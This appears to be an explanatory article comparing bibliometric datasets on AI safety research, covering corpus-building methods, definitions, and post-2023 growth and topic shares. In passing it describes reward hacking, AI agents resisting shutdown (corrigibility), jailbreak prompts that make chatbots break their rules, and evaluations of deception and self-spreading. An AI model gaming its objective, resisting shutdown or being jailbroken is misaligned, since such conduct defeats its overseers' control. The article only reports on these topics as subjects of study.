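# How AI safety research topics shifted after 2023: the bibliometric evidence

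## What can a count of safety papers tell us?

AI safety research looks for ways to identify, prevent and reduce unintended behaviour in AI systems. Much of it began outside computer science departments. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned this concern into five technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers didn't want. Ten years later, safety papers appear regularly at the big machine learning conferences, and several groups have tried to measure how that happened. They use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, which involves gathering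 papers, sorting them by topic and counting how many appear each year.

A count of safety papers shows how much researchers publish on a topic in the sources searched, but it doesn't measure the quality or importance of their work. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled a database of safety research in 2020, warned readers that the drawbacks of measuring research by papers or citations "are massive".

### Five kinds of safety work

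Interpretability research explains what happens inside a model. A modern AI system is a neural network, made up of millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and these are extremely hard to make sense of even for someone who has the file. An early attempt, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014), projected the activity of an image-recognition network's inner layers back onto pixels, so that a person could see which shapes or textures activated a given part of the network. Mechanistic interpretability is a newer and more ambitious strand that tries to recover the computations themselves. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) points out that the term "mechanistic interpretability" is recent, but that related methods have been around since the rise of deep learning, often under the label "explainable AI". A count that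 includes explainable AI will therefore show a much larger and older topic than a count that leaves it out.

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, puts them under "assurance", in a separate chapter from training models with feedback. Some are ordinary benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of questions. Others test for dangerous capabilities. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini models on persuasion and deception, hacking, spreading to new machines, and reasoning about their own situation. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

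Work on adversarial robustness tries to make models withstand inputs designed to make them fail. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a neural network label a school bus as an ostrich. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, proposed an explanation for such inputs and a quick way to make them. It had been cited more than 6,000 times, according to Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022). Red-teaming is the search for such failures. With chatbots it mostly means looking for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to break its rules.

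Alignment training pushes a model towards the behaviour its developers intend. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists among four canonical papers. They first had people write good answers to prompts, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then they had people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the first model further to give answers that the second scored highly. Raters preferred the trained version to the original GPT-3, even when the trained version was more than a hundred times smaller.

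Conceptual and theoretical work consists of arguments, definitions and proofs about AI systems and their goals. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, is typical. It examines what goals one could give an agent so that it would neither resist being switched off by its operators nor have a reason to press the switch itself. The paper contains no experiments. It analyses several candidates mathematically, none of which meets all the requirements. The most mathematical and philosophical part of this work is called agent foundations. Riedel and Deibel classify it as technical safety, alongside robustness, and put forecasting and governance in a separate category.

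### Count and share

The count of a topic is the number of papers on it in a year. Its share is that number divided by all safety papers of the year. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the topic | 20 | 40 |
| All safety papers | 100 | 400 |
| Topic's share of safety papers | 20% | 10% |
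| All papers at the same conferences | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Topic's share of all papers | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The topic's share halved even though its number of papers doubled, because the field's total quadrupled. In general, the new share divided by the old share equals the topic's growth factor divided by the field's, which here is 2 ÷ 4. A topic in a field that quadruples must also quadruple to keep its share, so its share can fall even if no one has stopped working on it.

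The last row of the table uses a different denominator and shows a third result, a small rise. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of ten conferences, reports safety papers as a share of all accepted papers so that readers don't mistake growth in the conferences for growth in safety research. That is sensible, but it doesn't measure a topic's share within safety research.

A topic's share of safety papers can also change sharply when there are few papers in total. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), which presents the AI Safety Research Tracker dataset (the Conference Tracker), found nine safety papers at three leading conferences in 2019. One paper more or less on any topic would have changed its share by about eleven percentage points.

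### Three ways to build a corpus

How researchers build a study's corpus, the set of papers they collect and classify, affects what they find. Christian Schoeberl, Autumn Toney and James Dunham concluded this about AI research in general in a 2023 report for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

The simplest method is keyword search, which finds the papers in a database that match chosen phrases. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, used 13 queries. The one for adversarial robustness was "adversarial examples". The one for value alignment required "value alignment" or "alignment problem", plus both "artificial" and "ethics". They adjusted the queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were on topic. That figure measures precision but not recall, the fraction of relevant papers that the queries find. For example, the value alignment query misses any paper on the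 topic that never uses the word "ethics".

Keyword searches return irrelevant papers when a term has two meanings, and miss relevant ones when vocabulary changes. Silva and Oduro give the example of "alignment", which can also mean lining up two images. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) had the same problem with language-processing papers. It excluded whole clusters on subjects such as medical text and code generation, which left 790 papers, and kept 281 of those. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers with words beginning in "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666, added 117 by following citations from influential papers, and had 383 after screening. Anyone who reads the results can see irrelevant papers, but changes in vocabulary are harder to notice. None of the 13 queries from 2020 contains "jailbreak", "red-teaming" or "human feedback", so anyone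 who reran them today could mistake a change in terms for a decline in research.

A classifier sorts papers by their text as a whole instead of by exact phrases. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues trained one in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). They converted each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then fitted a simple statistical model to separate known alignment papers from other papers that those papers cite. Given one paper of each kind, the model scores the alignment paper higher about three times in four (an "AUC" of 0.75). Newer projects, such as the Conference Tracker, use a large language model to assign categories based on written definitions.

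Errors in these counts typically occur at the border between categories. Silva and Oduro, who also use language models, call the definitions their main design decision, because the model does not learn from the data what counts as safety. They put general robustness and explainability in a separate class, and their safety category is narrower than Roytburg and Miller's for overlapping conferences. No outside authority can settle which definition is right. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found no authoritative definition to use, according to its *How we define AI safety tools*, so staff wrote one, labelled articles by it and built a classifier from the labels. Moving a border adds or removes a whole kind of paper at once, and the totals do not show that this has happened.

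The third method is a hand-curated list. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society) includes a paper only if concern about such systems directly motivated it. This excludes papers that would probably exist anyway, such as most work on adversarial examples. A keyword search can't apply that test, but a hand-curated list depends on whom the compilers know and when they stop looking. A commenter pointed out that the database included one robustness paper with Dan Hendrycks as first author and co-authors from DeepMind, but lacked another he first-authored the same year, which had four times the citations and no DeepMind co-authors. The compilers replied that the database leaned towards safety organisations, and if anything small ones, because those tended to answer their emails.

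Uneven coverage over time does more to distort a study of trends. Riedel and Deibel found 73 technical papers from safety organisations in 2019 and only 50 in 2020, a drop they could not explain. Late discovery of recent papers may account for some of it. With blog posts included, the count rose from 125 items to 161. Kirchner and colleagues saw a similarly sharp drop after 2019 in their collection from the preprint server arXiv, which extended a 2020 list. The drop disappeared when they ran their classifier over newer papers. Current lists have a related problem. Arb Research concedes that its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* mostly captures "legible work on legible problems".

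Many projects combine methods for identifying safety papers. For example, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 216 hand-picked safety and ethics keywords, used a language model to check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers.

### The field before 2023

Juric and colleagues covered papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a marked increase since 2015, mostly in interpretability and explainable AI. Adversarial robustness also grew strongly, and value alignment grew from a small base. Reward hacking and "interruptibility", the question of whether operators can safely stop an agent, had very few papers. The word "safety" needs care here, though, because much of this work looks like applied machine learning by people who wanted reasons for their predictions, and probably few of them thought of themselves as safety researchers. Decision trees (1,017 papers), fuzzy systems (929) and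 genetic algorithms (738) were among the most common techniques, and the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*.

Toner and Acharya, writing for CSET, instead chose three areas in advance: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a machine infers its objective from people rather than following one written by a programmer. They used keywords to find 42 candidate citation clusters, which are groups of papers with strong citation links to each other. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles and to eight by checking samples of abstracts. This method can find relevant papers that contain none of the keywords, because they are in the same cluster as papers that do.

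The eight clusters held 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the more than 1.9 million the brief counts in AI clusters overall. Robustness had 6,154, interpretability 5,004 and reward learning 4,039. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014 and began growing rapidly around 2017. Reward learning had grown more steadily, and most of it was robotics. Toner and Acharya thought it fit awkwardly under AI safety because much of the work seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

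Neither study had a category for evaluations. Toner and Acharya found a ninth cluster, 1,268 papers on AI risks and futures that included Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but it was not mainly technical, and they put it in an appendix. They also excluded a cluster of 548 language-processing papers because only about 16% looked relevant. Some papers in that cluster studied how neural networks represent language, a subject that large numbers of interpretability researchers took up a few years later.

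The biggest gap was grey literature, the posts and reports that appear outside journals and conferences. Juric and colleagues noted that many ideas appeared only in blogs and their comments, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of theoretical work, had decided not to publish most of its research. Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum, a curated site for safety researchers, and 707 from arXiv, and used an algorithm to sort them into five clusters. The largest, with 988 articles, was "alignment foundations", the theoretical work. Theory tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Theory was therefore the biggest part of the field in Kirchner and colleagues' study, while Juric and colleagues, within a few months of them in 2022, had put their more philosophical material in an appendix.

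Some of that difference comes from what one counts as a paper. A typical forum post is a smaller piece of work than a typical article, and one author, Stuart Armstrong, had written 154 of the 988. The forum only opened in 2018, which helps explain why the yearly total rose from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. But a journal search is just as misleading in the other direction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who ended their search of mainly peer-reviewed work on 1 November 2023 and left out forums, found that the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which included corrigibility and arguments about superintelligence.

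Their closing date falls in 2023, the year usually treated as the dividing line. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, giving any researcher with a browser a capable language model to probe and attack. In November 2023 the British government launched an AI Safety Institute, and the American government announced one of its own. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports an especially big jump in safety research in 2023, while Silva and Oduro, who count only conference papers, put the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024. Some lag at conferences is to be expected, since peer review takes months. The Conference Tracker attributes most of the growth to researchers from outside the dedicated safety organisations. The dividing line is still a convenience, as Ouyang and colleagues published their RLHF paper in March 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

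## Which datasets track safety research, and how much growth do they record?

Five sources count safety research from before and after 2023, but their coverage differs widely. ETO's online Research Almanac estimates the amount of English-language research on each of more than 20 topics, including AI safety. The Conference Tracker covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. Silva and Oduro cover those three and seven others. The arXiv genealogy, a history of the field from mid-2026, combines a table of 323 events since 2005 with yearly counts of papers on arXiv. Arb Research's annual "shallow review" of technical AI safety is an annotated directory, so its length is not a measure of the field's growth.

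| Source | Where it looks | What counts as safety | How papers get in | Safety total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles in a very large scholarly database | Broad, including robustness, explainability and bias | Classifier trained on rule-based labels | About 45,000 (2018–2023) |
| Conference Tracker | 55,794 papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Narrow, centred on highly capable systems | Language model, one reading | 2,328 |
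| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Narrow, almost the same classes as the Tracker | Language model, two readings | 2,182 |
| arXiv genealogy | arXiv preprints | Any paper that uses certain safety phrases | One combined keyword query | 7,672 (2021–2025) |
| Arb Research | arXiv, forums, blogs and lab websites | Technical work meant to prevent large unintended harm from future AI | Language-model filter, then people | About 800 links (2025 edition) |

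### Broad and narrow definitions

ETO uses the broadest definition. It defines AI safety as research on getting AI systems to "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This includes robustness, explainability, alignment, monitoring, testing and bias, as well as topics that few people would call AI safety, such as user training and systems that coordinate well with people. Papers on keeping a car's vision system accurate in fog or removing racial bias from credit scores would both count.

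The same definition excludes most theory, including research agendas and arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. Papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. An article on how widespread use of AI might destabilise governments is excluded because the effect is too indirect. Although the category is otherwise very inclusive, a philosopher's paper about the goals of future machines could easily fall outside it.

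The Conference Tracker and Silva and Oduro both sort papers into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability (which includes most explainability), and everything else. Silva and Oduro define safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because it matches the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities that would require a company to act. They wanted to find out whom such a definition leaves out. Of the 2,182 papers they classed as safety, none mentions Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract.

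Silva and Oduro's rules for classifying borderline papers affect their growth figures. They put attacks on image classifiers under reliability, but attacks on large language models under safety. They put methods for preserving privacy under ethics, but extracting training data from a language model under safety. If a research group attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025, its later work therefore counts as new safety research, though the group may have changed little except its target. Some of the growth Silva and Oduro record comes from shifts like this.

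The arXiv genealogy counts a paper as safety research if its title or abstract contains any of a list of safety-specific phrases and the paper is in a suitable arXiv subject category. It has no definition of safety research beyond these criteria, and nobody reads the papers to check the matches.

Arb Research's review selects work by its purpose, covering technical research that aims to stop future AI systems from having large unintended effects on the world. It excludes misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights, general capability tests, standards, legislation and automated cybersecurity. Other sources would count some of this work, such as defences against misuse. But the review includes blog and forum posts, which are mostly missing from the other four totals.

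### How the papers get counted

ETO built its classifier by weak supervision, which means training it on labels that are easy to produce but imperfect. It wrote simple rules to guess each article's label from keywords and other clues, then tested them on some of the articles that staff had labelled by hand. It kept the rules whose guesses were correct at least 74% of the time and used them together to label a separate training set. ETO trained the classifier on those labels, checked it on articles it had set aside, and ran it on every English-language AI article in the database.

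ETO mentions publication year as one of its clues. If a rule treats a recent date as a sign that an article is about safety, some of the recorded growth comes from the labeling itself. The amount depends on whether such a rule survived the test and how much weight it had. Every other source also shows a rise, so this effect probably isn't the main reason for ETO's.

ETO estimates that about 45,000 AI safety articles were published between 2018 and 2023. By its count, annual output grew 312% over that period, to a little over four times the 2018 level. That is an average of about 33% a year.

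ETO gives no yearly shares by subfield. Its current safety page has tables of countries, organisations and companies, but no data that would show whether interpretability had grown relative to robustness. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes the latest update, which moved the data to 2019–2024 and added a page on adversarial machine learning. ETO treats that subject as a separate branch of AI rather than as part of safety research.

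The Conference Tracker's procedure is simpler. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorts every accepted paper into one of the four classes based on its title and abstract. Each safety paper then gets one of 17 subdomains and a score on a seven-point rubric for how central safety is to it. The prompts, the code and the model's reasoning for each paper are public, so readers can check any label.

Silva and Oduro used their model to filter 69,290 papers in two passes. The first pass kept any paper that might be about safety, which left 3,172 candidates. The second classified each candidate by whether safety was a side note, a joint goal or the main goal. Dropping the papers that treated safety as a side note removed nearly a third of the candidates and left 2,182. The study covers only main conference tracks, so it excludes workshop papers and the separate datasets and benchmarks tracks that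 some conferences hold.

The arXiv genealogy first searched for exact phrases, then added synonyms, and then narrowed some searches that matched too many papers. The word "interpretability" alone, for instance, matched papers from all over machine learning. The genealogy gives separate yearly counts for 23 topics, but adding them together would count some papers more than once. A paper that uses interpretability to study deception, for example, could appear under both topics. To get a total for the field, the compiler joined the safety phrases into one query that counts each paper once. The table of events is much less useful for measuring growth, because the compiler filled in recent years in far more detail than early ones.

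For its 2025 edition, Arb Research collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum, and links from several newsletters and conference pages. This produced more than 3,000 links. A language model filtered them and suggested a category for each, but it missed things, and the team went through the filtered list by hand. They sorted what they kept into about 70 research agendas, spending around two hours on each entry. Papers can appear under more than one agenda.

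The review had about 200 links in its 2023 edition, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. It explains the increase by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown." Arb Research says the field is growing at around 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links would have become about 290 in two years, so most of the rise to 800 would come from looking harder. It isn't clear whether the 20% refers to people, papers or something else, and if it refers to people, papers could have grown much faster. Either way, the number of links is a poor measure of output.

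The 2025 edition also changed the categories. It replaced the main division between "control" and "understanding" with one between "black-box" methods, which treat a model from the outside, and "white-box" methods, which look inside it. It made evaluations a top-level section and added sections on subjects such as training data and multi-agent systems. The team also grouped agendas less by their well-known leaders and more by the type of solution. These changes make sense in a guide to the current year's work, but they mean that section lengths can't simply be compared between editions.

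The automated part of the work went wrong at least once. A reader from AE Studio, which has its own entry, pointed out that three of its papers had correct links but invented titles, and that a critique listed beside them didn't exist. Errors like these wouldn't change the overall picture of the field, but they are a reason to check individual entries before relying on them.

### The two conference counts share a design

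In both the Conference Tracker and Silva and Oduro, safety rises from 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 to a little over 6% in 2025. The two counts have so much in common that their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The ten-conference study and the Tracker cover many of the same papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 40,885 of the study's 69,290 papers, or 59%. The study's combined totals for those three conferences match the Tracker's exactly for 2020, 2022 and 2023, are within one paper for 2024, and differ slightly for 2021 and 2025.

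The categories also match. Both have a class for "frontier and misalignment" safety and another that combines truthfulness, reliability and explainability. All 17 of the Tracker's safety subdomains, from interpretability to AI welfare, are among Silva and Oduro's 19, which add evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, and third-party auditing. Silva and Oduro don't cite the Tracker. They adapted their subdomains from published research agendas, and both projects may have drawn on the same ones.

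Finally, the Tracker used DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Silva and Oduro used two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a closely related model. If models from this family tend to label ordinary machine learning papers as safety research when a person wouldn't, both counts will be too high. Silva and Oduro reran samples through Gemma, a model from a different family, but with the same prompts. This tests how the model applies the definitions, not whether the definitions are sound.

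So the two counts are better thought of as one method applied to overlapping sets of papers. They show that the trend holds on a second reading and when language-processing and ethics conferences are added. The arXiv genealogy, which uses neither a language model nor these categories, is a more independent check.

### Growth from 2023 to 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of an annual collection of AI statistics, has a newer count. Its chapter on responsible AI uses keywords to find papers at six conferences: the Tracker's three, the general AI conference AAAI, and the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT. The count was 992 papers in 2023, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Responsible AI is broader than safety, so the most relevant figure is for one of its four subtopics, "security and safety". A paper can count towards more than one subtopic.

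| Year | Conference Tracker | Silva and Oduro | arXiv genealogy | Stanford HAI, security and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | – | – | 162 |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) | – | 168 |
| 2021 | 31 (0.7%) | – | 351 | 215 |
| 2022 | 48 (1.0%) | – | 427 | 285 |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) | 890 | 276 |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) | 2,191 | 521 |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 3,813 | 641 |
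| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 (8.3%) | – | – | – |
| Growth, 2023–2025 | 7.4-fold | 8.0-fold | 4.3-fold | 2.3-fold |

(Percentages are shares of all accepted papers. Silva and Oduro's totals leave 126 papers for 2021 and 2022 together.)

All four series rise most steeply between 2023 and 2024 and more slowly the year after. The highest growth figure is more than three times the lowest.

The number of safety papers at conferences grew partly because the conferences grew. The Tracker's three conferences accepted 6,619 papers in 2023 and 12,249 in 2025, or 1.85 times as many. Safety's share of those papers rose 3.98-fold, so the number of safety papers rose 7.4-fold (1.85 × 3.98). In Silva and Oduro's data, total papers rose 1.88-fold and safety's share rose 4.27-fold, so the number of safety papers rose about 8.0-fold. Acceptance rates at the Tracker's conferences stayed between 20% and 30%,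 so the expansion came from more submissions rather than easier reviewing.

The arXiv count grew 4.3-fold over the same two years. Some of the difference from the conference counts comes from peer review delays, because conference papers from 2023 include a lot of work from 2022, before most of the surge. Moving the arXiv comparison back a year, to 2022 and 2024, gives 5.1-fold growth, which is closer to the conference figures but still well below them.

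Strictness probably accounts for more. Silva and Oduro say that safety's share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower after the second reading than after the first, in every year. They conclude that the generous first reading didn't create the upward trend. They're right about the direction, but a fixed gap changes a small share proportionally far more than a large one. Adding it back raises the 2023 share from 1.5% to 3.0–3.5%, and the 2025 share from 6.4% to roughly 8%. The number of papers that passed the first reading therefore grew only about 4.5- to 5-fold. That is close to the arXiv figure, which also includes papers where safety is a minor topic.

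The choice matters even more over a longer period. Silva and Oduro's headline figure is a 13-fold rise in share between 2020 and 2025, but the first reading alone would have given a rise of about three- to fourfold. With only 34 confirmed papers in 2020, the growth rate depends heavily on which borderline papers are included.

Stanford HAI's figures are a more extreme case. For 2023, its keywords matched 276 papers on security and safety at six conferences, while the Tracker had 101 safety papers at three. For 2025, the keywords matched 641 papers at six conferences, while the Tracker had 744 at three. The keywords evidently match an older line of research on security and robustness that the Tracker classifies elsewhere, which raises Stanford HAI's 2023 count. They must also miss many newer papers, perhaps because these use different vocabulary or because the Tracker counts interpretability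 as safety, while Stanford HAI has a separate subtopic for transparency and explainability.

Security and safety papers rose from about 3.2% of accepted papers in 2023 to 4.0% in 2025, based on Stanford HAI's counts divided by the conference sizes that Silva and Oduro give. This rise is modest compared with those in the other series. Taken alone, it would suggest that safety research grew slightly faster than an already fast-growing field, while the Tracker alone would suggest that safety research had been transformed. The Tracker is the better guide to research on highly capable models, but Stanford HAI's slower rise is probably more accurate for safety research in the broadest sense.

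The 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences. So far, the Tracker has 999 safety papers out of 11,979 at ICLR and ICML, which together accepted almost as many papers as all three conferences did in 2025. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as it did last year, with the same share on safety, the 2026 total will be about 1,400. The share of papers on safety is easier to compare across years because it has been similar at all three conferences. It rose from 6.1% to 8.3%, a slower increase than in 2024.

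### Why safety can be 2% of AI research and also 8%

ETO estimates that AI safety makes up about 2% of AI research, which it calls "a drop in the bucket." The Tracker's latest figure is 8.3%. The two figures differ more because of the years they cover than because of their denominators, though the denominators also contribute. ETO divides by all AI research, including applications in fields such as medicine and farming, whereas the Tracker divides by papers at three conferences where safety researchers often publish.

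ETO's 2% covers 2018 to 2023, mostly before the surge, while the Tracker's 8.3% is for 2026 alone. Of the Tracker's 22,661 papers from 2019 to 2023, 215 (0.9%) were safety papers. ETO's share for roughly the same years was about twice that, even though its denominator includes all AI research, because ETO defines safety much more broadly.

Newer data from ETO allow a rough update. The Almanac currently lists 11,829 safety articles by authors at American organisations in 2019–2024, or 21% of the total, so there must be about 56,000 safety articles in all. ETO also says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety would then be a little under 3% of AI research. Over the same period there were more than 130,000 articles on large language models, over twice as many as on safety.

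The two editions aren't comparable, so the move from 2% to nearly 3% shouldn't be read as a trend. ETO changed its underlying database between them, including its records of where authors work. American organisations had 30% of the 45,000 articles in the earlier edition, or about 13,500, but fewer than 12,000 in the later one, even though it replaces 2018 with the much busier 2024. Real output can't have fallen like that.

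Stanford HAI also reports a figure of about 8%, which is easy to confuse with the Tracker's, but it is for responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy and explainability as well as safety. It reports that responsible AI made up between 7.6% and 8.0% of papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, and that this share has been flat since 2019 except at AAAI, where it fell from about 13% in 2024. Within this category, the number of papers on transparency and explainability rose only from 393 to 405 between 2023 and 2025, while the conferences nearly doubled in size, so that subtopic's share fell as the share for security and safety rose.

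Silva and Oduro do not find this balance, because they class most explainability papers as neither ethics nor safety. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of papers throughout, while safety rose from almost nothing and overtook it in 2025. Together they grew from about 5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 12% in 2025.

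## Did interpretability gain or lose share?

The number of interpretability papers rose steeply in every dataset that tracks them, but the datasets differ on the topic's share of safety research. At the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro cover, that share fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. In the Conference Tracker, interpretability started out behind adversarial robustness, overtook it in 2023, and is now the largest topic, with 657 of 2,328 safety papers over all years (28%). On arXiv, its share seems to have fallen until 2024 and then partly recovered. The two conference counts conflict mostly because of a few dozen papers published before 2023.

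### The fall from 56% to 33%

Silva and Oduro's percentages are for a group called "interpretability and understanding", which also includes monitoring. That hardly affects the result, since only 18 of the group's 779 papers are about monitoring. The size of the early sample matters much more. They confirmed 34 safety papers from 2020, so the group's 55.9% share that year is just 19 papers. For 2025 there were 1,282, so 32.5% is about 417. Interpretability papers increased 22-fold in five years, but their share fell because safety papers overall increased 38-fold.

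A percentage based on 34 papers is imprecise. If we treat the 34 as a random draw from all the safety work that conferences might have accepted that year, the Wilson method (a standard way to calculate a percentage's margin of error) gives a 95% interval of about 39% to 71%. For 2025 the interval is 30% to 35%. These ranges don't overlap, so chance alone probably didn't produce the fall, but the share could have fallen by anywhere from about 7 to 39 percentage points. Silva and Oduro themselves mark shares as unstable for any year with fewer than 50 papers.

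The figures for 2021 to 2024 are more reliable. Subtracting 2020 and 2025 from the group's total leaves 343 papers out of 866 safety papers, or 40%, with a margin of error of about three points either way. So even without 2020, interpretability's share in this dataset fell from about 40% to 33% in 2025, though this is a much smaller drop than the one from 56% in 2020.

These intervals allow for chance but not for labelling mistakes. When Silva and Oduro gave a sample of papers to a second language model, it chose the same group of topics as the first model 85% of the time. At that rate, the models would disagree about roughly five of the 34 papers from 2020, and moving five papers into or out of interpretability would change its share by 15 points. The models agreed less about whether safety was a main aim of a paper, a judgement that determines how many papers go into the denominator of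 each share. On that question, Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46.

### Where the early robustness papers went

In the Tracker's data, adversarial robustness was the largest topic in 2020–2022. In Silva and Oduro's data for 2020, robustness, safeguards, evaluations, unlearning and several related topics together made up 18% of safety papers (about six papers).

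The two projects must have labelled papers differently, because the choice of conferences can't explain this on its own. If their labels had matched, the Tracker's 26 safety papers from 2020 would all be among Silva and Oduro's 34, and at most six of them would be about robustness. If robustness was still the Tracker's largest topic that year, its three conferences would then have had at most six interpretability papers. The other seven conferences had only eight safety papers in total, so all ten could have had at most 14 interpretability papers, but Silva and Oduro counted 19.

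Silva and Oduro's rules for borderline papers suggest one reason interpretability had a large share in 2020. They don't count research on the robustness of image classifiers as safety, but they do count interpretability research if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even when the model is a toy. Few researchers had a highly capable language model to attack in 2020, so most research on robustness, which would otherwise have been interpretability's biggest competitor, fell outside the safety category. Interpretability research on equally modest networks could still be included.

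Researchers then began attacking chatbots, and their papers did count as safety. This lowered interpretability's share without anyone having to give up interpretability.

The Tracker must also exclude most work on image classifiers, since it has only 105 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, whereas Toner and Acharya found 6,154 papers in their robustness clusters. But it evidently includes more of this work than Silva and Oduro do. Over all years, it has 298 papers on adversarial robustness, compared with their 127, even though it covers fewer conferences (it does also include 2019 and part of 2026). With only 105 papers over three years, a couple of dozen borderline cases can easily change which topic is largest.

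A rough calculation shows how sensitive the trend is to the number of image-classifier papers counted. Adding 26 of them to each of Silva and Oduro's safety totals for 2020 and 2025 would put interpretability's share at about 32% in both years, and the fall would disappear. Adding 100 to each would make the share rise from 14% to 30%. The ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020, and it would be surprising if fewer than 26 of them were about making image classifiers robust. The real number would differ between the two years, so this calculation doesn't give a corrected trend.

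A broader definition of safety would also bring in more explainability research. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that both had classified. They had put about 583 (31%) of Roytburg and Miller's 1,882 safety papers under reliability, along with about 153 (44.5%) of the 344 explainability papers. Moving both sets back into safety would mostly add papers on subjects such as robustness, uncertainty and verification, but it would also add an older kind of explainability research that has grown slowly. Stanford HAI's keyword count for transparency and explainability barely changed between 2023 and 2025. Interpretability therefore probably gained share if the definition is widened only for robustness, but the direction is unclear if it is widened for explainability as well.

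### The arXiv series

The arXiv genealogy avoids these borderline decisions by counting phrases. Its interpretability search covers mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders (explained below) and probing. Probing means testing whether information, such as a word's grammatical role, can be read from a model's internal activity. The table shows the result divided by the genealogy's count of all safety papers.

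| Year | Interpretability papers | All safety papers | First count divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 19.7% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19.0% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14.0% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 11.7% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17.2% |

An earlier version of the search used the bare word "interpretability", and the count fell severalfold when the compiler dropped it. Researchers often use the word to promote their work. The abstract of a paper on a model for analyzing X-rays might include "improved interpretability" even if the work didn't examine anything inside the network. If the word had stayed in the search, the series would mostly have tracked the growth of machine learning.

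The percentages in the table divide the results of one search by those of another, so they aren't true shares. A paper on sparse autoencoders that never uses a safety phrase adds to the interpretability count but not to the safety total. Such papers may well be common. In Silva and Oduro's data, 37% of safety papers describe no harm, and only 2% of interpretability papers mention harm to people in their abstracts, compared with 22% of red-teaming papers. The ratio could therefore change simply because interpretability researchers mentioned safety more or less often.

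Taken at face value, the series shows that interpretability has lost a little share since 2021 but gained share since 2023. Interpretability papers have grown 9.5-fold since 2021, compared with 10.9-fold for safety papers. Since 2023, they have grown 5.3-fold, compared with 4.3-fold for safety papers. All of the gain since 2023 came in 2025, when interpretability papers increased 2.6-fold.

The conference data show no recovery in 2025, but they may lag arXiv, since most of that year's conference papers date from 2024 or early 2025, around the low point on arXiv. If the recovery is real, it should appear at conferences in 2026. The arXiv recovery may also only reflect "sparse autoencoder" becoming a fashionable phrase, because a search built around a field's newest terms will tend to show that field growing fast.

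### A new name for older work

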